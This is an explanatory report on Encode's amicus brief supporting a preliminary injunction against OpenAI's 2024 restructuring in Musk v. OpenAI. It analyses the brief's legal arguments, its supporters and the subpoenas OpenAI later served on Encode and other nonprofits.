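# Encode's amicus brief supporting an injunction in Musk v. OpenAI (December 2024)

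## What was the dispute, and why did Encode enter it?

On 27 December 2024 Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, asked a federal court in Oakland, California, for permission to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Musk had asked the court to stop OpenAI from restructuring into a for-profit enterprise while the lawsuit was undecided, and Encode supported that one request. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief, but on 4 March 2025 she refused the request.

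### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began as a charity that funded its research with donations. Musk and its other founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. (the OpenAI nonprofit) in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Its mission, as later worded, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and cloud companies added computing credits and discounts. Fortune (2024) put Musk's total at $44.6 million over five years, which is consistent with OpenAI's account.

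By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build AGI, far more than they could hope to get from donors, so they needed investors, who would expect a return. OpenAI (2019) announced a compromise it called a "capped-profit" company, a subsidiary that could give investors and employees a financial stake but limited what they could earn from it. First-round investors could get back at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

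OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its for-profit subsidiary. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, came before their financial returns. This basic arrangement was still in place in 2024, although OpenAI had by then raised billions of dollars, released ChatGPT and reached a valuation of $157 billion.

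### The plan of December 2024

In the last week of 2024, OpenAI's board published a plan to change this. The for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. It would issue ordinary shares and name OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, at a value determined by independent financial advisers, and hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business."

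The nonprofit would survive, and OpenAI predicted that it would be one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. But it would go from controlling the company to owning part of it. OpenAI did not say how large its stake would be, or whether its shares would carry any special power over safety decisions.

OpenAI's stated reason was that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, at a time when large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. It said investors were willing to provide the money, but at this scale they wanted conventional equity and a less unusual structure. OpenAI also objected that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. Encode's brief makes clear that its lawyers saw this restriction as an advantage.

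Encode's brief dates OpenAI's post about the plan to 26 December, but the post itself is dated Friday 27 December, and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*, gives the same day. The board said it was still evaluating the change, and Ghaffary noted that OpenAI had been in talks about it with regulators in California and Delaware.

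### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left the nonprofit's board in February 2018. In 2023 he founded xAI, which competes directly with OpenAI and was a public benefit corporation, the legal form that OpenAI now wanted. He first sued OpenAI in state court and dropped that case. On 5 August 2024 he filed a new complaint in federal court, and Encode later filed its brief in that case, though it was not a party. Musk alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had persuaded him to donate by promising a charity that would put people ahead of profit, and had then built a business.

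Musk's lawyers expanded his complaint on 14 November. Their *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024) gave three reasons, alleging that the conversion was now "in full swing", with a two-year deadline for finishing it, that OpenAI and Microsoft were pressing investors not to fund rivals, and that OpenAI's safety practices had got much worse. Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024) reported that the number of claims rose from 15 to 26. The new version also added xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former member of OpenAI's board, as plaintiffs, and Microsoft as a defendant. In October, OpenAI had called the federal suit a campaign to harass it for Musk's competitive advantage.

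A lawsuit of this size can take years, and the restructuring might be complete before it ended. On 29 November Musk's side therefore moved for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops someone from acting while a lawsuit is still undecided. Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), in *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, asked the court to bar OpenAI, Microsoft and the other defendants from:

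1. making or enforcing agreements under which investors would not fund OpenAI's competitors, such as xAI;
2. sharing board members between Microsoft and OpenAI, or benefiting from sensitive information obtained that way;
3. furthering the conversion of OpenAI, Inc. to a for-profit enterprise, or transferring its material assets, including intellectual property;
4. causing OpenAI, Inc. to do business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

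Encode backed only the request about the conversion. That request rested on one of the 26 claims, breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is a legal arrangement that binds donated property to a charitable purpose, and Musk said his donations had created one. His lawyers pointed to an email of 20 September 2017 in which he told Altman and Brockman that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. By his account, they gave him that assurance, and he donated at least another $10.3 million in cash. The lawyers compared this with a California case in which the court held that a donor who had given $1 million for a medical professorship at UCLA could sue over a breach of the gift's conditions. They added that if OpenAI finished converting before trial, undoing the conversion would be slow and expensive for everyone, including new investors.

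Musk's standing, meaning his legal right to bring the claim, was in doubt from the start. American law gives donors little room to sue a charity after they have donated, and Fortune described such attempts as typically doomed.

The wording of the request also did not quite match OpenAI's plan. Musk's lawyers drafted it four weeks before OpenAI published the details, and they referred to converting the nonprofit itself. Under the published plan, the nonprofit would remain a nonprofit but give up control of the business. The requested ban on transferring assets could still cover that if control counts as an asset, and Encode argues in its brief that it does.

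### What Musk had to prove

Gonzalez Rogers set out the governing test in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). It comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 decision of the US Supreme Court, and it has four factors. The person who wants the injunction must show that:

- they are likely to succeed on the merits, meaning that they will probably win the underlying claim;
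- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of equities favors them, which is a comparison of the hardship to each side;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the court in Oakland, applies the test on a sliding scale, so a strong showing on one factor can offset a weaker showing on another. Usually, this means a plaintiff who can't show a likely win can get an injunction by raising "serious questions" about the merits, if the balance of hardships tips sharply in their favor. They must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that the order would serve the public.

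Under this scale, every plaintiff must still show at least a fair chance of success on the merits, or questions serious enough to require litigation. Even an overwhelming public interest in stopping OpenAI would not have been enough if Musk had no viable claim. This limited how much Encode could help him, because its brief addressed the public interest and not his personal claim.

Musk's lawyers gave that factor about one page of a 25-page argument, which left room for others to add to it. They wrote about competition, the diversion of charitable assets and the departure of safety staff from OpenAI. But Musk owned a competitor, and an outside group could make the safety argument without that conflict of interest.

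### What an amicus brief can do

An amicus needs the judge's permission, or "leave", to file a brief in this court. Judges have wide discretion and usually grant it, and a party's objection does not block the filing. Musk's side consented to Encode's brief, but OpenAI, Microsoft and two individual defendants, Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton, did not.

An accepted amicus brief joins the court record and the judge can consider its arguments (Fortune, 2025), but she does not have to agree with them or answer them. An amicus has no claim of its own in the case and cannot supply one that the plaintiff lacks. An amicus brief is also a poor way to introduce new facts. When twelve former OpenAI employees offered their own brief in the case, Gonzalez Rogers rejected it, partly because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. Encode's brief relied mainly on statutes,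 court decisions and OpenAI's own public statements.

### Encode in 2024

Encode was four years old and had recently shortened its name from Encode Justice. Sneha Revanur founded it in July 2020, at 15, to fight Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with software that scores how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. KTVZ, a local news outlet, traced Revanur's interest to an analysis that found one such program wrongly rated Black defendants as future offenders far more often than white ones. Voters rejected the measure that November, and the group turned to other uses of algorithms, including surveillance and disinformation. By 2024 Encode Justice also listed catastrophic risk from advanced AI among its concerns, and argued that campaigners should not have to choose between addressing present harms and future ones.

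Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) described the group as a network of over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. The country count is a little uncertain, because six months earlier EFF (2024), a digital-rights organization allied with some of Encode's chapters, had reported over 1,000 students across more than 40 US states and 30 countries. Encode may have expanded in between.

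Encode's best-known work on advanced AI was a California bill, SB 1047, which would have placed safety obligations on developers of the most powerful AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists Encode Justice as one of three co-sponsors, the outside groups that formally promote a bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, less than three months before Encode went to court. Some of the same people were involved in both efforts. Nathan Calvin, who had spoken for another co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was Encode's general counsel by December. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who endorsed Encode's position in the lawsuit, had also endorsed the bill, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

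The veto probably made going to court more attractive, though Encode did not give this as a reason. Encode told the judge that OpenAI had made binding commitments to the public as a charity, that the restructuring would undermine them, and that a movement of young people was "uniquely qualified" to speak for the public. That last claim is a stretch, since state attorneys general ordinarily enforce charitable trusts. But nobody with an official duty to the public was arguing for the injunction. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had not responded when Musk's lawyers asked him to join as a plaintiff, and they had named him as a defendant instead.

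The brief helped Musk, but Encode stated that no party's lawyer wrote any part of it and that only Encode and its own lawyers contributed money to prepare or submit it. The lawyers were from the Los Angeles firm Raines Feldman Littrell, and Tyler Whitmer signed for them. Encode's statement does not cover its general funding. In 2024, Encode Justice had listed several foundations as funders on its website, including the Omidyar Network and the Heising-Simons Foundation, along with unnamed individual donors.

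Encode filed the brief on Friday 27 December 2024, the date on both the court's stamp and the lawyers' signatures, though press accounts give several dates. Encode (2024) said in a press release on 29 December that it had filed "today", which probably started the confusion. Gizmodo's *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI* then reported a filing on Monday, which would be the 30th, and SiliconANGLE's *Encode and the ‘godfather of AI’ join Elon Musk’s bid* (2025) treated it as news on 1 January. Encode therefore filed on the same day as the date printed on OpenAI's announcement, and its brief already cited that announcement.

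## What did the brief argue, and do its arguments hold?

Encode's lawyers addressed only the public interest. They did not argue that Musk was likely to win, and they took no side on his antitrust claims. They argued that the public has an interest in safe AI, that moving control of OpenAI from a charity to a public benefit corporation would undermine safety, and that no payment could compensate the charity for what it gave up.

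Even if every step of the brief's argument holds, its conclusion is about the long run. A preliminary injunction would only have delayed the restructuring until trial, and Encode did not discuss what might go wrong before then. Musk's lawyers had partly addressed this by arguing that a finished conversion would be hard to undo.

### The public's interest in safe AI

Encode began with law that nobody was likely to dispute. In *Stormans v. Selecky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that the public interest matters when an injunction could affect people beyond the parties. OpenAI's business easily meets that condition, since by the company's count more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week in December 2024.

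Encode's evidence of danger came partly from Altman, a defendant. He had signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. His signature made it awkward for OpenAI to call the risk fanciful. Encode added that a judge could doubt the extinction risk and still see a public interest in safety, because AI already contributes to biased decisions, disinformation, the erosion of democracy and job losses. This second argument is weaker than it seems, because Encode never explained how a nonprofit board would reduce disinformation or job losses, and both of the safeguards it went on to describe concern AGI.

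Encode also cited two opinion polls. In a Pew Research Center survey from late 2023, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and 70% agreed that reducing the extinction risk should be a global priority. The institute released its poll to mark its launch as an advocacy group, and the question behind the 70% figure closely follows the statement Altman signed. The polls are decent evidence that Americans worry about AI, but none of the quoted results concerns who should control OpenAI.

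One commenter in the forum discussion *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* complained that the polls made the brief read more like a policy argument than a legal one. That description is fair, but a judge can hardly weigh the public interest without considering policy.

### What directors would owe, and to whom

The second step contains most of the brief's legal argument. Encode first showed that OpenAI had promised safety to government agencies as well as to readers of its website. In its federal tax filing for 2022, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to make a financial return. When it registered as a charity in California in 2017, it said it wanted to help the world build safe AI and spread the benefits widely. In its charter, it also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal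 duty to act for someone else's benefit, or for a charity's purpose, rather than for one's own benefit.

OpenAI has since dropped the earlier mission wording from its tax filings. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings and found that the 2024 one mentions neither safety nor financial return. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the change with the restructuring. The change fits Encode's fears, but a description on a tax form does not determine directors' duties.

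Encode relied on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware Supreme Court decision in which Justice Walsh wrote that the people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is outside the charity's legal powers. Encode also cited *Gassis v. Corkery*, a 2014 Delaware ruling in which the court read *Oberly* to mean that a charity's board owes fiduciary duties to its beneficiaries. Encode said that OpenAI's beneficiary is humanity.

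*Oberly* is good authority for the duty, but the charity's directors won the case. Delaware's attorney general challenged a deal in which the foundation swapped its largest asset, about 1.1 million shares in a company chaired by the foundation's own president, for shares in American Express. The court let the deal stand because it was fair to the foundation. Walsh also wrote that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions when they are valid on their face, and that Delaware law leaves protecting the beneficiaries to the attorney general.

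Another passage in *Oberly* counts against Musk's claim for breach of a charitable trust. Walsh distinguished a charitable trust from a charitable corporation, whose founder gives money outright and accepts the more flexible rules of corporate law. OpenAI is a charitable corporation. Musk's lawyers relied on California precedent, so *Oberly* did not settle the matter. Encode was not defending this claim.

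Walsh looked to a charity's certificate of incorporation and bylaws to determine the extent of its directors' duties, but Encode quoted neither document for OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, quoted the certificate in an April 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to the quoted passage, OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not to advance anyone's private gain. Encode's phrase "bound by law to ensure the safety of advanced AI" is an interpretation, because the passage does not include the word "safe", though it is reasonable to read safety into it since unsafe AGI would hardly benefit everyone.

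Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Encode was therefore right that OpenAI's professed duty to humanity would not carry over to the PBC's board. The directors would still have to take the mission into account, but they would owe that obligation to the company and its stockholders.

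Encode quoted section 365(b) in a footnote but left out the end of the sentence, which protects directors. When directors balance the three interests, they satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This helps Encode's case because directors could neglect safety with little fear of losing a lawsuit. But the same protection would let them put safety ahead of profit, which Encode's argument does not account for.

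### Who could take the directors to court?

Delaware's attorney general can sue the directors of a Delaware charity. For a public benefit corporation (PBC), section 367 of the Delaware Code lets only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares enforce the balancing duty. At OpenAI's $157 billion valuation, 2% would have been worth about $3.1 billion. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

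Even large stockholders rarely try to enforce a Delaware PBC's public benefit. Not For Private Gain (2025) followed up in May with a second letter, whose signatories included Tyler Whitmer, who had signed Encode's brief, and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. The signatories wrote that there had been no reported case of stockholders enforcing the benefit in more than a decade, and that an attorney general has no direct authority over a PBC board that puts profit before purpose.

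In April the coalition had also warned that only stockholders with strong reasons to want more profit would be able to sue. The coalition overlooked the OpenAI nonprofit, which was to become a stockholder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) estimated that the stake under discussion in January 2025, reportedly about $30 billion, was 9% to 19% of the company. The nonprofit could have used that stake to sue, and an attorney general could have pressed it to do so. This would still be a much weaker check than the existing one, in which the attorneys general oversee a board that manages the whole business.

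The charity structure's clearest advantage over a PBC is enforcement, but Encode barely used this argument. The brief mentions in passing that the PBC lacks an "enforceable commitment to safety" but does not discuss section 367 or the attorneys general's powers.

### If a rival gets close first

Encode named two safeguards that it said OpenAI would lose. One is the stop-and-assist commitment in OpenAI's charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. Encode asked how a for-profit company that must seek a return for investors could legally do that.

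OpenAI had itself presented the promise as a safety measure. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, along with the cap on investors' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. But the promise is looser than Encode's quotation suggests. Encode omitted the charter's next sentence, which leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI's own leaders would judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and had reached those odds.

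Suppose that a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within 18 months, and that helping it would wipe out most of OpenAI's expected profit. The law would treat the two kinds of board differently:

| | Board of a charity that controls the company | Board of an ordinary PBC |
|---|---|---|
| What must directors consider? | The charitable mission; profit matters only as a means to it | Stockholders' finances, the people affected and the stated public benefit |
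| May they stop and help? | Yes | Yes, if the decision is informed, disinterested and not absurd |
| Must they? | Only if carrying on would clearly threaten the mission | No, as long as they balance the three interests |
| Who can challenge them? | Mainly the attorney general | Holders of at least 2% of the shares |

A PBC's directors could legally help a competitor, which answers Encode's question. A Delaware ruling from July 2026, too late for Encode or OpenAI to use, makes this clearer. *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Cook, 2026) considered a student-loan PBC that had accepted $20 million in emergency financing from two of its lenders. The deal would raise the lenders' combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued because it diluted their shares.

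Cook dismissed the suit. He held that a PBC's directors have no duty to get the best price when they sell control, because they must also weigh other interests. The stockholders had complained only about the search for a better deal, which concerns just one of the three interests. He suggested that a company would fail the "sound judgment" test only if it got nothing at all in return.

Under that standard, OpenAI's directors would probably be safe if they helped a rival in return for a fee, shares or a say over safety. Giving everything away would be riskier. The standard comes from one trial judge's decision about a loan company, so it isn't conclusive. Encode's question would have been much harder to answer about a conventional corporation, whose directors may consider other people's interests only as a means of benefiting stockholders.

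Encode would have done better to ask what could make a PBC's board keep the promise. Investors would press that board to continue, and stockholders elect its directors. The charity's board answers to no stockholders, but it too could decide in good faith to continue, perhaps because it distrusted the rival. A court would be reluctant to interfere with that decision. Either board could choose to help the rival, but the charity's board would have more reason to, and a public official would be watching it.

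OpenAI could also have written stronger duties into the PBC's certificate. Not For Private Gain proposed in its May letter that the certificate put the mission above all other interests. Encode compared the charity with a default PBC, which was reasonable because OpenAI had offered nothing more in December 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to put the mission first in safety and security decisions. The PBC also adopted the charter, though not in its certificate.

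### The power to cancel equity

The other safeguard was the nonprofit board's power to cancel equity. Altman described it in an October 2022 text message, which OpenAI (2024) published two weeks before Encode filed its brief. He was answering a complaint from Musk and showed his draft to Shivon Zilis before sending it. He wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". If building AGI became too dangerous, the board could in principle wipe out the investors' and employees' stakes, which would remove the financial pressure to continue.

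Encode did not cite a contract for this power, and the company's operating agreement was not public. The message does not explain what would count as a safety need or whether anyone would be compensated. The agreements that investors and employees signed give some support for the power, because they put the charter first even if those who signed lose their entire stake.

Encode thought it was obvious that the board could not cancel investors' equity after the restructuring. That is nearly right. OpenAI planned to issue ordinary shares, and owning some of them would not let the nonprofit cancel anyone else's. The PBC could have adopted share terms that allowed cancellation, but OpenAI had not proposed any, and investors who were asking for conventional equity would probably have refused them.

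### Did nonprofit control restrain OpenAI?

Encode did not mention that the nonprofit's board had used its most basic power, firing the CEO, only once, and that the firing was reversed. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

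The directors had a clear legal right to fire Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff, who had a well-funded alternative. A board would probably face the same problem if it tried to cancel everyone's equity or hand the company's work to a rival. But the directors had not publicly described the dismissal as a safety measure, so employees never had to choose openly between Altman and a specific safety decision. A board that cited a well-documented danger might get more support.

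The episode weakens Encode's claim that the existing structure offered reliable protection, but it does little to support the restructuring. A nonprofit that struggled to control OpenAI as its legal manager would have had even less influence as one stockholder among several.

### Is control over AGI priceless?

In the third step, Encode treated control of OpenAI as itself a charitable asset. OpenAI had warned investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play" after AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". Encode argued that, if so, no sum could adequately compensate the nonprofit for giving up control over such a transformation, and selling that control at any price would harm the public.

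Treating control as an asset is sound, because buyers routinely pay extra for a block of shares that brings control of a company, as Walsh noted in *Oberly*. But this also means that control ordinarily has a price. In February 2025 Musk himself led a $97 billion bid for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. *Elon Musk says he’ll withdraw his $97 billion bid for control* (Botros, 2025) reported that he would drop the bid if Altman halted the conversion. Fortune (2025) pointed out that a state could block OpenAI's plan if it thought, given the bid, that the nonprofit was getting too little. On this view, a high enough price for control would solve the problem.

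OpenAI's claims don't support "priceless" either. OpenAI warned investors that it was unsure what role money will play, not that money will become worthless, and such a warning is a poor basis for a valuation. The claim that AGI will be built once was also outdated. In the post announcing its plan, which Encode cited, OpenAI described vibrant competition and said it now saw its mission as a continuous objective, not the building of any single system. If several companies build AGI, whoever controls OpenAI controls only part of what happens.

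Trying to calculate the value doesn't help much. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes estimates by the economist Anton Korinek that put the worldwide value of AGI between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion. The accompanying assumptions about OpenAI's share would make the company worth $30.9 trillion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the post and strongly opposed the restructuring, called the $30.9 trillion figure "deeply silly", partly because additional profits have diminishing value.

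Not For Private Gain made a better version of the argument in April 2025, arguing that no amount of money would advance the charity's purpose more than control over a leading AI company. This requires only that control be better for this particular mission than anything the nonprofit could buy, not that AGI have infinite value. The contrast with *Oberly* also helps this argument. The foundation in that case existed to hold investments and give away the profits, so exchanging one set of shares for another left its purpose intact. OpenAI's purpose concerns how AGI turns out. Even at a fair price, its nonprofit would have had far less influence over AGI, and under the December 2024 plan it would have spent its new wealth on other causes.

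### Could the mission survive without the capital?

Encode did not respond to OpenAI's argument that it needed far more money and that investors wanted conventional shares. If an injunction had cut off the money, a less careful company might have reached AGI first, and the public could have been worse off. OpenAI did need large sums. In December 2018, Musk told its leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed "billions per year immediately".

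The charter partly supports each side. In it, OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what happens, and that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Staying at the cutting edge requires money. But OpenAI also says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. OpenAI could therefore fall behind without its mission failing, if a responsible developer was ahead.

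OpenAI's later actions favor Encode on the narrower question of control. In 2025 OpenAI said it could raise the capital it needed as a PBC still under the nonprofit's control. Ending that control was the part of the December 2024 plan that Encode had asked the court to stop. OpenAI did have to change its structure to satisfy investors, who got conventional shares and an end to the profit caps.

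## Who backed the brief, who opposed it, and how did OpenAI respond?

Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, both prominent AI researchers, endorsed Encode's position but did not sign the brief. They gave different reasons in statements included in Encode's press release dated 29 December.

Hinton said OpenAI had made safety promises in its charter and had received "numerous tax and other benefits" as a nonprofit. He thought that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field. Encode's lawyers had cited OpenAI's tax filing only for its description of the mission, so the point about tax benefits was new. That point is fairly weak, because the nonprofit was going to receive shares in return for what it gave up. If the price was fair, the value that tax-exempt donations had helped create would stay with a charity. His point about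 the message to others is stronger. If OpenAI could attract donors and staff as a charity and drop the restrictions once they became burdensome, other founders could plan to do the same, which would be a problem even if AGI were decades away.

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was more concerned with power. He said the board existed to stop OpenAI "from exposing humanity to existential risk" (human extinction or something comparably bad) and was giving up its ability to do so. He also called it abhorrent that "only" investors' profit-and-loss calculations should decide whether humanity survives. That overstates the change, since a PBC's directors must also weigh the public benefit. The board's power was also less secure than Russell implied, as Altman's quick return in 2023 had shown. But Russell was right that the nonprofit's directors would lose their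 legal authority to stop the company.

### Were they supporting Musk?

Encode backed only one of Musk's requests, and Hinton's statement did not mention Musk. SiliconANGLE went too far in reporting that Encode was "joining forces with Elon Musk", and so did Gizmodo's headline that Hinton supported Musk's lawsuit.

Encode could reasonably say that it was defending the public interest, but supporting the injunction also meant helping Musk, who badly wanted it. Hinton seems to have been uncomfortable with this. In April 2025 he endorsed a separate appeal to the attorneys general and wrote that he was happy to see an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk".

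### The defendants' objections

The service list in Encode's motion shows that the law firm Dechert represented Microsoft, Hoffman and Templeton. The four refusals to consent to the brief therefore came from two legal teams, Dechert's and OpenAI's. Microsoft also filed a written opposition to Encode, which Law360 lists among the case documents, but the judge accepted the brief.

In public, OpenAI was mostly arguing with Musk. Two weeks before Encode filed, OpenAI had published old emails and text messages to show that he had once wanted it to be a for-profit. If he did, that undermines his claim that he was misled, but it doesn't address Encode's argument, which didn't depend on Musk's donations. OpenAI's announcement of the restructuring was more relevant, but it wasn't a reply to the brief, which cited it.

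### Opponents outside the lawsuit

Encode was one of many groups trying to stop or change the restructuring. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had appealed to the authorities in September 2024. In December, Meta asked California's attorney general to block the conversion, warning, much as Hinton did, that startups could enjoy a charity's advantages until they were ready to make a profit. But Meta competed with OpenAI and also supported Musk's effort to represent the public in court. A coalition of California nonprofits mainly wanted the OpenAI nonprofit to receive a fair price for what it was giving up.

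In April 2025 more than 30 people, including Hinton and Russell, signed the first Not For Private Gain letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its three main authors included Sunny Gandhi, Encode's political director, and Tyler Whitmer, who had signed Encode's brief and by then ran the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST).

Unlike the brief, the letter was addressed to officials who could enforce the charity's duties themselves, so it didn't depend on Musk having standing. It could also propose remedies that Musk had not requested, such as replacing the nonprofit's directors or appointing an independent body to oversee them. In the same month, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, noting that he appeared to have a personal and financial interest in OpenAI's assets through xAI. Hinton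 wanted to avoid being associated with that interest.

### The subpoenas

In August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

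OpenAI justified the demands by citing its own claims against Musk. It accused him of harassing the company through public statements, lawsuits and a "sham" takeover bid. NDTV reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed those claims to proceed in August. OpenAI could therefore look for evidence that Musk was organizing its critics. It also had a reason to ask about Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI, Musk had approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the bid.

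Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the company's nine document requests, which thezvi transcribed in *OpenAI #15*. Six concerned Musk, his possible allies or attempts to buy OpenAI. For example, OpenAI asked whether Musk had helped found Encode or donated to it. It also asked about contacts with Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

The other three requests were much broader. OpenAI asked for:

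- the name of everyone who had contributed money to Encode, with amounts and dates;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it;
- all documents and communications about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety, "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

Read literally, the request about OpenAI's structure covered Encode's drafts of its amicus brief. The request about SB 53 covered Encode's private discussions with legislators while they were still debating the bill.

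### SB 53 and the charge of intimidation

SB 53 requires certain developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. It also protects whistleblowers. Encode had worked on the bill, and Governor Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025.

Calvin waited until then to give his full account because, he told Goldman, he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. On 10 October he wrote on X that OpenAI had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to "intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them". He said Musk did not fund Encode, had no role in it and had never spoken to its staff. Calvin accepted that OpenAI might have questioned Encode about Musk and its funders in good faith, but he objected to a demand, delivered to his home,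 for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

The episode strained Encode, which had three full-time employees, even though it handed over nothing. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, reported that lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

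Kwon replied that the SB 53 request had nothing to do with opposing regulation. He wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards. That understates the change OpenAI sought. In a letter to Newsom's office, it had asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice. Kwon pointed out that OpenAI had signed the European code, so the change might have exempted it from much of the bill. OpenAI therefore had a clear interest in how Encode was lobbying, though this does not prove that it wanted the documents for that purpose.

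### Groups that had filed nothing

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had not filed anything in the lawsuit. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, had helped publish a long report on OpenAI's history and organized an open letter about the restructuring that drew more than 10,000 signatures. On 19 August a process server knocked on his door in Oklahoma while he was in California. OpenAI then emailed him two 15-page subpoenas, one for him and one for the group.

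These subpoenas did not mention SB 53, but they also demanded a full list of funders and everything the group had about OpenAI's governance. Johnston said he would have answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish". The group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. Field reported that complying would have exposed confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one because of the dispute.

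NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas. OpenAI reportedly asked one of them, LASST, about SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and about a later bill that might have blocked the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation also received a subpoena, although it said it had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

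### Was OpenAI entitled to ask?

Kwon's best argument is that Musk, a rival, had sued OpenAI, tried to buy it and looked for allies. Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in support of part of Musk's case, and it had not fully disclosed its funding. Kwon wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". According to The Decoder, OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary told reporters that the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who was funding them.

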